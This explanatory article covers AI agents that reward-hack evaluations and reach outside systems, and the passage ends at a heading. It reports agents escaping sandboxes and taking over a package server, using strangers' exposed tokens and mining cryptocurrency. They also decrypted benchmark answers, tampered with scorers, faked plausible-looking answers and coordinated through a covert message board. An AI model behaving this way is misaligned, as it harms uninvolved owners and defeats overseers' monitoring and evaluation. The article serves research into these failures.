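# When AI models cheating on evaluations harm real outside systems

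## Evaluations, scorers and reward hacking

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer or an outside tester gives to a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line, and act over many steps without a person directing each one. A program called the scorer decides whether each attempt passed. Some agents have tried to pass in ways the testers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents being tested had acted against computers, accounts or people that had no part in the test. In the best-known case, agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

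The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes agent evaluations as a way to measure economically valuable skills such as debugging software. It warns that agents can also use the tools they have in these evaluations to cheat.

### A hacking test from start to finish

Most of the incidents began in tests of hacking ability, usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent passes by retrieving a secret string, the flag, from a target machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) documents one such test in detail, with 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software that the maintainers had already fixed.

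A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It starts with a prompt that briefly describes the agent's environment and its goal, which is to turn a known flaw that so far only makes a program misbehave into a working attack. The agent also receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that it is not allowed to leave. In ExploitGym the sandbox is a container, an isolated share of a larger machine, with four processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. The program under attack runs in a separate container. The agent can send the program requests and have it reset when something breaks.

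The model then works in a loop, writing out some reasoning (its chain of thought), issuing a command, and using the result to decide what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 issued about 375 commands per task on average. The transcript records all this, and later investigators have had to rely on it heavily.

Every run has a limit. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, and laboratories also set limits in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, to find the upper limit of their ability. Many agents in those tests ran for several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the independent evaluator METR carried out with Redwood Research.

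A run appears to succeed when the agent submits the flag. ExploitGym generates a new flag for each target and stores it where no legitimate request can reach it, so having the flag is evidence of a break-in. But real software has many flaws, and an agent may get to the flag through an easier one than the task names. Wang and colleagues therefore score in two stages. A simple comparison checks the flag, and then a second AI model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent used the specified flaw.

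The second stage changes the results a good deal. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the flaw it had been told to use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. Sometimes the agent had stumbled on a better flaw close to the named one. More rarely, it had decided that the named flaw was useless and looked for another way in. It may have been right, because nobody has a worked solution for every ExploitGym task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, in which case an agent cannot pass by the intended route.

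### Filters off, doors ajar

Companies that sell access to these models add cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking activity. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked every attempted attack, 88.2% of them before the agent had used a single tool. That result is reassuring about the product, but a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters and reveals almost nothing about the model's underlying ability. OpenAI wants to measure that ability so that it can decide what safeguards a release needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has a similar reason. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tries to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

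With the classifiers switched off, a model may still refuse because of its own training, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times in ExploitGym and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did 23 times. But the classifiers cannot distinguish a practice target from a stranger's server, so a tester who switches them off to allow attacks on the practice target also removes their protection for outside servers. The sandbox then becomes the main safeguard for those servers.

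Isolated test environments usually still allow some network access, because programming depends on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public collections. An agent that cannot install packages will fail tasks for reasons unrelated to its skill, but one with full internet access can look up the answers, so testers allow limited access. Wang and colleagues used a program that blocks all connections except those to a short list of addresses for installing packages and fetching development tools. OpenAI ran its own package server, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory, so that agents could fetch packages without contacting the public collections directly.

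The agents can reach a package server of this kind, and the server can reach the internet, so a weakness in the server is also a weakness in the sandbox. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, the package server became the agents' main way out. Many agents also shared the same server, and METR points out that the product does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could see traces of one another. Neither problem would have mattered much with a weaker model, but these agents were being tested on their ability to break software, with the filters off, and could use that ability on the package server.

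In other cases, nothing blocked agents from reaching the internet. AISI deliberately gave them access in one test so that they could download tools, and some testers left a connection open by mistake.

### What reward hacking is

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test suite published in May 2026, defines reward hacking as an agent getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process without accomplishing the intended task. Researchers also use a broader term, specification gaming, for any case in which a system meets an objective as literally stated but not its intended purpose, whether or not the system is being scored.

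The classic example of reward hacking comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat race. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

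DeepMind (2020) later gave the technical reason. The targets were a shaping reward, a bonus along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such a bonus can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that each position has a fixed value and the agent receives only the difference in value between its previous and current positions. A full lap then adds no net reward, since the boat ends where it began. Targets that reappear break this rule because the boat gains reward on every lap.

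The boat in 2016 did not have to trick any program, and no rule kept it out of the lagoon. Hacking tests, by contrast, set a scope, which is the systems and methods the agent may use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules in order to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. By this definition, an agent that attacks the scorer to get its flag is both cheating and hacking its reward, whereas the boat only hacked its reward.

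Weak scorers are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five sets of command-line tests and found 323, or 16%, that leading models could pass by gaming the scorer when given only the task description. That figure measures how many tasks can be gamed, not how often models game them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also warns against combining different behaviours into one rate, such as fooling a model that grades answers, tailoring code to visible tests and tampering with the machine that runs the test.

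### How training can strengthen it

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. In one common form, the model makes a batch of attempts at the same task. The training program compares each attempt's score with the batch average, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The program uses only the score, so it reinforces a cheat as strongly as an honest solution with the same score.

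Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a model tries such a task sixteen times, failing honestly fifteen times for a score of 0 and cheating once for a score of 1. Each honest attempt scores slightly below the average of one sixteenth, and the cheat scores far above it, so training slightly discourages the honest attempts and strongly reinforces the cheat. On a solvable task, any honest success would be reinforced too. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it struggles to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended, and it found cases in which workarounds had earned a reward.

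Evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive but limited. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of a single pair of models under a single protocol. On a test of reward hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant that had gone through further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

A more controlled experiment looked at motive, or something close to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, worked with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain style of code while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned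 the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy wrote in the first style, and subtracted:

grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when the other authority favours it

If the copies wrote in that style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The comparison cancels out any general tendency to use the style, because both copies would share it. The gap trended upward from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader stayed near zero.

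So more reinforcement learning was associated with more deference to what the model believed its grader preferred. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, skipping every difficult test without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave well if it expects good behaviour to score well. Still, the two seem to occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

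Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, but how often they tried showed no clear trend as models grew more capable. AISI attributes the differences largely to how each developer trains its models. More capable models can, however, get further when they try to cheat.

### When cheating reaches other people

Much cheating stays inside the sandbox. For example, an agent might search the evaluation software for a leaked answer or give itself extra privileges on the machine where it runs. The damage is that the score overstates what the model can do.

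Crossing the sandbox boundary is more serious. The agent reaches a network or machine that the designers meant to keep it out of, such as the laboratory's internal servers or the open internet. The laboratory no longer controls where the agent acts, even if nobody else has been harmed yet.

A model may also interact with an outside system, which is a computer, account or service whose owner has not agreed to be part of the test. Reading a public web page for hints may be cheating, but it treats the site much as any visitor would, unlike logging in with a stranger's password.

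An agent need not pass through these degrees in order. AISI reports that agents in its test with open internet access took action against real people and organisations without escaping any sandbox. An earlier AISI case mixed the degrees, because the agent used a third party's service to target the tester. A configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code on that service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It set off a security alert and did no damage.

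A case counts as reward hacking that harmed outsiders if it meets three tests. First, the action must have served to raise the score. Transcripts are the natural evidence for this, but they are incomplete, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Second, the action must have departed from the intended route. This is easy to establish when the instructions were explicit, as in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, where agents were told to use only the specified flaw. It is harder when the instructions did not address the action, as with AISI's agents, which had not been specifically told to refrain from tricking people online. Third, the owner of the affected system must not have agreed to take part, which one can generally check by asking.

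None of the three tests requires malice, or even that the agent knew what it was doing. They also set no minimum level of damage, so a failed attempt and a deep intrusion can both qualify. Some documented cases meet all three tests. Others are disputed, often because it is unclear what the agent believed was real. For example, an agent told to break into a fictional company may attack a real one because it believes that company is its practice target. The owner never agreed, and the agent was certainly trying to get the flag, but it is debatable whether the agent left the intended route or followed it to a machine outside the test.

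## Early cases of models leaving their test environment, 2024 to April 2026

Agents were getting outside their test and training environments well before the summer of 2026. Developers disclosed most of these cases in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Some of the agents were clearly trying to pass a task, but others did things that could not have raised their scores, and it is still unclear why.

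### A broken challenge in 2024

OpenAI (2024) described an early case in its September system card for the o1 models, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The company was testing o1-preview on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, one of which required the model to break into software running in a separate container and retrieve the flag. A bug in OpenAI's testing system kept that container from starting, so the task was impossible.

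When the agent could not connect, it treated the failure as a possible network fault and searched the test network for its target. It found the control interface of Docker, the program that starts and stops the containers. OpenAI had left this interface reachable by mistake, and through it the agent could see every container on the host machine, including the broken one. The agent briefly tried to find out why that container would not start, then stopped and launched an altered copy of the challenge that gave it the flag.

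The episode affected nobody outside OpenAI. The company said its testing system did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security and had stayed secure. It called the behaviour benign troubleshooting of the sort it expects from a model. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because the agent, given an impossible goal, gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way to achieve it. Both descriptions fit. A human contestant might well have looked at the host machine too, but an honest one would have reported the fault instead of claiming the flag.

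The agent was not a strong hacker. The finished o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated the version in this episode at about the same level. Most of the solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. A model with modest skill could therefore leave its assigned target if someone had left access to another system unsecured.

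This version of o1-preview had not yet gone through OpenAI's additional safety training. When OpenAI reported on the full o1 model that December, it had not seen the same reward hacking on its hacking tasks. OpenAI had also changed its evaluation methods in the meantime, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the model.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The next case occurred during the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), briefly describes the incident.

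Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

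In one instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This type of connection can let someone at that address bypass the firewall and access the machine. The team also found that the agent had used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

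The team had its own software for restricting each sandbox's network access, but it was the cloud provider's firewall that raised the alarm. The team did not explain how the traffic reached that firewall. It listed only harms and risks to itself: lost computing time, higher bills, and legal and reputational exposure. It described the other end of the connection only as an external address, so any effect on outsiders is unknown.

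ROME can be hard to group with the other cases because mining cryptocurrency does not help an agent fix a program. The team called the mining an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning roughly that it was a means to some other end, but did not identify that end. The agent may have been reproducing code from its training data, or it may have run a program without understanding what the program would do. These are guesses, and matching timestamps cannot confirm either one. The published evidence shows an unauthorised action during training but gives no good reason to call it reward hacking.

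The team responded with more training. It built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that nudges the agent to change protected system files, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour. It also conceded that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped" in safety and controllability.

### Looking for the answer key

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, gave a much clearer example of an agent pursuing a score. The test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In a multi-agent version of the test, one agent divided the work among other agents, which could search the web, open pages and run code.

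The test was working properly, but some of its questions were extremely hard. In one run, the agents processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. After hundreds of failed searches, Claude Opus 4.6 began to reason about the question itself, which was so oddly specific that it looked like an exam question. The model went through known benchmarks one by one, identified BrowseComp, and found that its makers had published the encrypted answers and that the key was in publicly available code. It then decrypted all 1,266 answers, using a copy of the file from Hugging Face.

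This happened on two questions. The model checked one decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, sometimes because a site required a login. In four of those runs, the model put so much effort into finding the benchmark that it never produced a usable answer.

To outsiders, the model had read public pages and downloaded a public file. Anthropic did not consider this an alignment failure, because it had not restricted how the model could search. That is a reasonable view of the rules, although people who write web research tests don't intend models to use the answer key. Anthropic also said the episode raised concerns about how far a model might go to finish a task, and it urged other researchers to expect models to work against their tests.

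A later correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lowered the multi-agent version's score slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check for cheating had flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic reran those questions without the leaks, and the model still answered eight correctly. Only two questions involved decrypting the answers, so most of the 11 must have involved some other kind of leak.

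In other tests, Anthropic did tell Opus 4.6 not to cheat, but this only partly worked. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the model cheated 50% of the time without special instructions and 23% of the time when the prompt asked it to report unreasonable tasks. In tests where it operated a computer through the screen, it often worked around broken tasks even when the instructions discouraged this. For example, when asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it.

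Similar behaviour appeared in ordinary work, outside any evaluation. An Anthropic employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it without asking. It was presumably just trying to finish the job. This was not evaluation hacking, but an agent with this habit is a risk in a sandbox that contains misplaced passwords.

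### The early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, largely because of its hacking ability. By then the company had seen a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes some of them.

One of these cases is easy to misread because the model had been told to do most of what it did. In a behavioural test, a simulated user instructed it to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model gained access to the wider internet and emailed the researcher, as instructed. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

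Anthropic interpreted the posts as an attempt to demonstrate success. That is plausible, but the model had already sent the message that would prove its success, so the task alone does not easily explain the posts. Anthropic also stressed that the model had not shown that it could reach its own weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) or any of the company's internal services. The company reported no harm to outsiders.

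The clearest score-driven behaviour came during training. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with the help of another model and found some in which Mythos Preview got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, 300,000 transcripts would include about 150 attempts and 30 successes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete the task.

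The model had used the same technique when asked to escape, so that test had covered something it also did unprompted when a shortcut was useful. More broadly, in about 0.2% of training episodes, the model gave itself extra access after hitting an obstacle, and instructions against this did not always stop it.

Anthropic had tried to remove tasks that rewarded such shortcuts. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that checks before training found and fixed many faulty tasks but missed others, and that the model trained on some of those it missed. Anthropic did not estimate how much those tasks reinforced the model's habit of taking shortcuts.

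In another incident, an early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method that the instructions had prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that the final figure should not look too accurate. Another version was asked to stop one evaluation but shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite being specifically warned to be careful. Early versions also searched for passwords and access tokens, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

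After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that in these cases the model was trying to complete assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding tasks less often than any earlier Claude model, but it could do far more when it did misbehave.

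Anthropic had anticipated some danger, so it held a 24-hour review before letting employees use the model widely as an agent, the first time it had held such a review. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only during later, monitored use. Anthropic said this was because very long sessions are hard to simulate, the worst behaviour is rare, and a day is too short to look for much beyond blatant failures. It still judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

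### METR's collection

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, based on access to the most capable internal models of four companies, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report included cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such cases.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes incidents ranging from sandbox escapes to invented results. METR graded each incident on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope. It found elements of both in 25 incidents.

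| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that asked not to be named | 2 |

The total of 44 does not show how often such incidents occur or how companies compare. Thirteen of the 44 come from the Mythos Preview system card, so they overlap with the incidents above. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. None of the public incidents came from Google or Meta, which may only mean that those companies had published less. METR warned that much more severe incidents could have gone unreported or unnoticed.

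The collection also includes incidents with different motives. The 18 from METR's capability tests came from its review of cheating, so a score was at stake. METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use, where the agent was usually working for a person and no scorer was involved. The incidents are evidence that agents overstep their limits, but only some are evidence that evaluations cause this.

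### What these cases foreshadowed

Much of what happened in July 2026 had happened before on a smaller scale. Given an impossible task, the o1 agent targeted the system that ran the test. Opus 4.6 searched for a benchmark's answers when honest work failed. During training, Mythos Preview got onto the open internet from a sandbox with a short list of permitted connections, without being asked to escape. Testers could reasonably have concluded that a model skilled at hacking, given a very hard task and a limited connection, would sometimes try to get out through that connection.

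Harm to outsiders was much harder to foresee from these reports. None names an outside organisation that an agent broke into, or describes large numbers of supposedly separate agents building on each other's work. The developers' mild verdicts also depended on circumstances that could change. OpenAI could call the o1 episode benign partly because its other protections had held, and Anthropic could excuse the BrowseComp searches because the answers were public.

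Public reporting also lagged behind the incidents. Opus 4.6 had already been involved in an intrusion in January 2026, during a capture-the-flag test wrongly left connected to the internet, and OpenAI had further incidents in May.

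## Rewarded workarounds in OpenAI's training before July 2026

OpenAI's incidents in May happened while the company was training new models by reinforcement learning, so a model could learn to repeat a workaround that earned a high score.

### A missing file

On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet to complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, the task referred to several Google Drive links, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make OpenAI's package server, one of the few tools it could reach, fetch the outside material. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server in the process. OpenAI has traced one earlier file of this kind to 20 April but does not explain what it was for.

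On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. Somebody had accidentally left out a key file, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The agent reasoned that an agent in another environment might have a copy, so it left a note on the package server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It did not expect much to come of this, having written "but likely no" in its chain of thought when it considered asking other agents.

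The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. OpenAI had given the experiment controlled web access, and the agent first searched for the file in the ordinary way. When that failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there, using a Hugging Face user's access token. The token, which works much like a password, was already exposed online.

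OpenAI mentions no damage from that search and does not say whether the agent found the file. But the agent was trying to complete its task with the login of someone who had not agreed to take part, and finding a stranger's key in public does not give permission to use it. The search took place two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### From notes to a message board

Also on 13 May, other agents exploring the package server found notes like these and began to leave their own. They could do this without breaking into anything, because the shared login OpenAI had given its agents for downloading packages also let them write files that other agents could read. Over time, the agents came to use the notes as a message board.

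Agents running different models on different tasks could use the board, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). An agent that got stuck could therefore use what another agent had discovered on an unrelated problem, possibly days earlier.

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, but on a fraction of tasks it gives them an official tool for delegating work and exchanging messages, and cooperation helps them succeed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report in August, suggests that the habit of cooperating spread from those tasks to ones where the tool was switched off. In the cases OpenAI found, an agent often first left a file somewhere as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the file, infer that it was not alone, and start using the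 same place to communicate.

OpenAI illustrates this with an invented message in which an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Such an exchange could raise both agents' scores, and training would then reinforce it. OpenAI states that training did reinforce improvised communication, but it has not published a real exchange with the reward it earned. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts the invented message among the most specific details in the technical report.

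### Onto the internet

On 26 May, agents succeeded in getting the package server to send requests to the internet for them, which the spreadsheet agent had tried to do. They relied partly on information from the message board. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time, but training continued.

That evening, agents in an unrelated research project went further on Hugging Face. They had controlled web access and were looking for a particular file, which they requested from two datasets, one published by OpenAI. They also found six exposed user tokens and used them to write a file to a repository linked to a user's account and to create a repository. They then set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay their web requests. A minute after it first worked, an agent used it to search Google for the file.

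The agents set up a second relay program, under another user's account, just over an hour after writing their first file. They also applied for access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that any of this was connected to the July break-in. Still, the agents had altered content on an outside company's platform under other people's names, which went much further than the search on 13 May.

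### The takeover of the package server

By 12 June, the agents could direct the package server to outside addresses of their choice and to one of its own internal interfaces. On 17 June, agents using a second copy of the server had the first two-way exchange that OpenAI has confirmed there.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was training its internal research model, the unreleased and highly persistent model that later carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Accounts of the Black Hat talk disagree about when this training started. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was testing the model from 7 May, which would mean it wrote the earliest notes. Willison describes two models, an experimental one whose training began on 7 May and the persistent one, whose training began on 11 June. SC Media also gives a June date for the persistent model.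 The June date seems more likely, and it would mean that a month of other agents' notes was available when the model started training. OpenAI confirms that the model trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

The takeover began on 26 June, in an ExploitGym evaluation. That morning, an agent had posted precise instructions for reaching the internet through the server. In the evening, agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them give the shared login administrator rights. "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" one of them wrote in its chain of thought. Within 22 minutes, they had created two new administrator accounts. METR read the transcript of the agent thought to have gained administrator access first and found that it had also come across a message board during its run.

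OpenAI did not stop the evaluation after an alert on 27 June. By 29 June, agents were running their own commands on the server and using the message board to share credentials and results. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a clean copy and withdrew the shared login from new work. This wiped the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

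The server was OpenAI's own, so the outage mainly hurt OpenAI. But wiping the server left the model with whatever habits it had learned in training.

### Two workarounds that earned a reward

OpenAI does not say whether the agents in the May episodes were rewarded for their workarounds. While investigating the origins of the July attack, however, it found two other agents that were.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could check its version by sending inputs to the original and looking at the outputs. The agent found a weakness in this setup that let it write files to the place where the original was stored. It used this access to get the program and submitted an exact copy as its own work. The scorer gave it a positive reward.

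An exact copy can score highly because it behaves exactly like the original. Its effect on training depends on how the other attempts scored. OpenAI has not published the real scores or the scoring rule, but suppose the score was the percentage of outputs that matched, and three honest attempts scored 70, 80 and 90 while the copy scored 100. A common training method compares each attempt with the batch average, which here is 85. It would reinforce the copy for scoring 15 points above average and the best honest attempt for scoring only 5 above. It would discourage the other two honest attempts because they scored below average, although both contain real programming work.

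In its simplest form, this method also applies one score to everything the agent did in an attempt, so the reward strengthens the search for a weakness and the intrusion as well as the copying. The agent had wondered whether there might be "a grading integrity issue", but it reasoned "We just need solve. Fine." and went ahead, and the reward strengthens that excuse too.

The other agent had to publish a post on a locally running social media site, with a displayed time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no setting for the time. The agent explored its surroundings widely and discovered that its browser was running with full control of the machine. It used this to give itself the same control, then interfered with a running program so that the post displayed the required time. It too received a positive reward.

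This is harder to call cheating because the post did show the time the task demanded, while the copied library gave a false impression of the agent's programming ability. But nobody had meant the agent to take over the machine, and a scorer that checks only the finished post cannot detect how the agent changed it. An agent that stopped and reported the missing setting would presumably have scored nothing, as on other impossible tasks.

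Neither agent affected anyone outside OpenAI, and few future tasks will involve changing the time on a post. But the general approach of looking for extra access when a tool doesn't work will earn reward on many tasks with missing files or broken tools, provided scoring depends only on the result. In a large training run with many such tasks, a model could learn this approach without ever seeing the same obstacle twice.

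### What changed during training

After the July incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the records of millions of past runs, including the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs. Most of the cheating it found was simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, so what should count as cheating is not always clear.

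OpenAI also tracked more serious behaviour over one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model. As the run progressed, agents probed their surroundings more often, for example by searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of their tools. They did this especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

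The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but its serious forms, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply, which anyone watching only the total would have missed. This can happen when serious cases are rare, and OpenAI had to plot them on a magnified scale. As a hypothetical example, if 100 in every 10,000 runs involve some unauthorised communication throughout training, the serious cases among them could rise from 1 to 10 without changing the total.

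These measurements depend on monitors that OpenAI tuned with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour involved in the July attack, so the monitors may miss kinds that nobody thought to look for. The monitors also rely partly on what agents write in their chain of thought. If the model became more open about its intentions during training, the measured rates could rise even if its behaviour stayed the same.

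### What one training run can establish

Agents were already probing their surroundings and passing each other data during training, so the behaviour began before the July tests. Its rate also rose, as one would expect if rewards were strengthening it, and the copied library and the altered post confirm that at least some workarounds earned rewards. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the July hacking tests.

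The caution is justified because other things besides an agent's rewards can change during a training run. The model usually becomes more capable, so a late version may succeed at probing that an early version would have abandoned. The message board also accumulated techniques, so an agent that arrived late could find more to read and more agents to talk to, and might share more data for that reason alone. Infrastructure failures at OpenAI would also have raised the probing rate, since agents probed more when their tools failed.

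OpenAI's chart of probing covers only part of one run, and more than one run contributed to the model. OpenAI also reports that cheating in general rose over the contributing runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show the cause. Comparisons between models don't show the cause either. OpenAI reports that a separate model, built for long tasks, often kept trying when a sandbox blocked it, while earlier models stopped. The new model may have kept trying because it was more persistent or because it was more skilled.

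A better test would run saved versions of the model from different points in training on the same tasks, with the same broken tools and an empty package server. Højmark and colleagues used saved versions of o3 in a similar way to study reward-seeking. If the later versions still probed more, the model itself must have changed. To find out whether the rewards were responsible, OpenAI would have to train a second copy from the same starting point without rewarding workarounds.

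OpenAI has not published either comparison. METR and Redwood Research could not supply them, because their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR also could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

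## The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's users can publish a dataset on its website, keep it private, or make others apply for access. When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open the files and prepare a preview of the first few rows. The servers therefore routinely process strangers' files, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

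OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own machines, and neither Hugging Face nor the benchmark's makers were involved. But some users had stored files on Hugging Face that seemed to come from ExploitGym or from CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark. Agents that were stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold such material and searched for it.

### The tests resume

When the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. The two relevant models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and the internal research model, which only a few OpenAI employees used, for research. The internal model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had also trained it to work well with other agents.

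The repairs to the package server kept agents inside the sandbox only briefly. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached a public bug-tracking site, about three hours after the earliest run METR examined had started.

Agents started a new message board the same day. OpenAI had wiped the old one, but agents could still create folders on the server, and they began writing messages in the folder names. METR traces the main board to one agent that experimented with folders for about seven hours, decided its task was impossible, and posted a request for ideas at about 23:00. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01. It may be counting the agent's test entries, or messages on a smaller board that METR says other agents were using by 17:00.

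Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 other agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Over the next few days, the agents worked out conventions for labelling messages, addressing one another, sending files in pieces and settling conflicts when two agents wanted the same equipment.

### A base outside OpenAI

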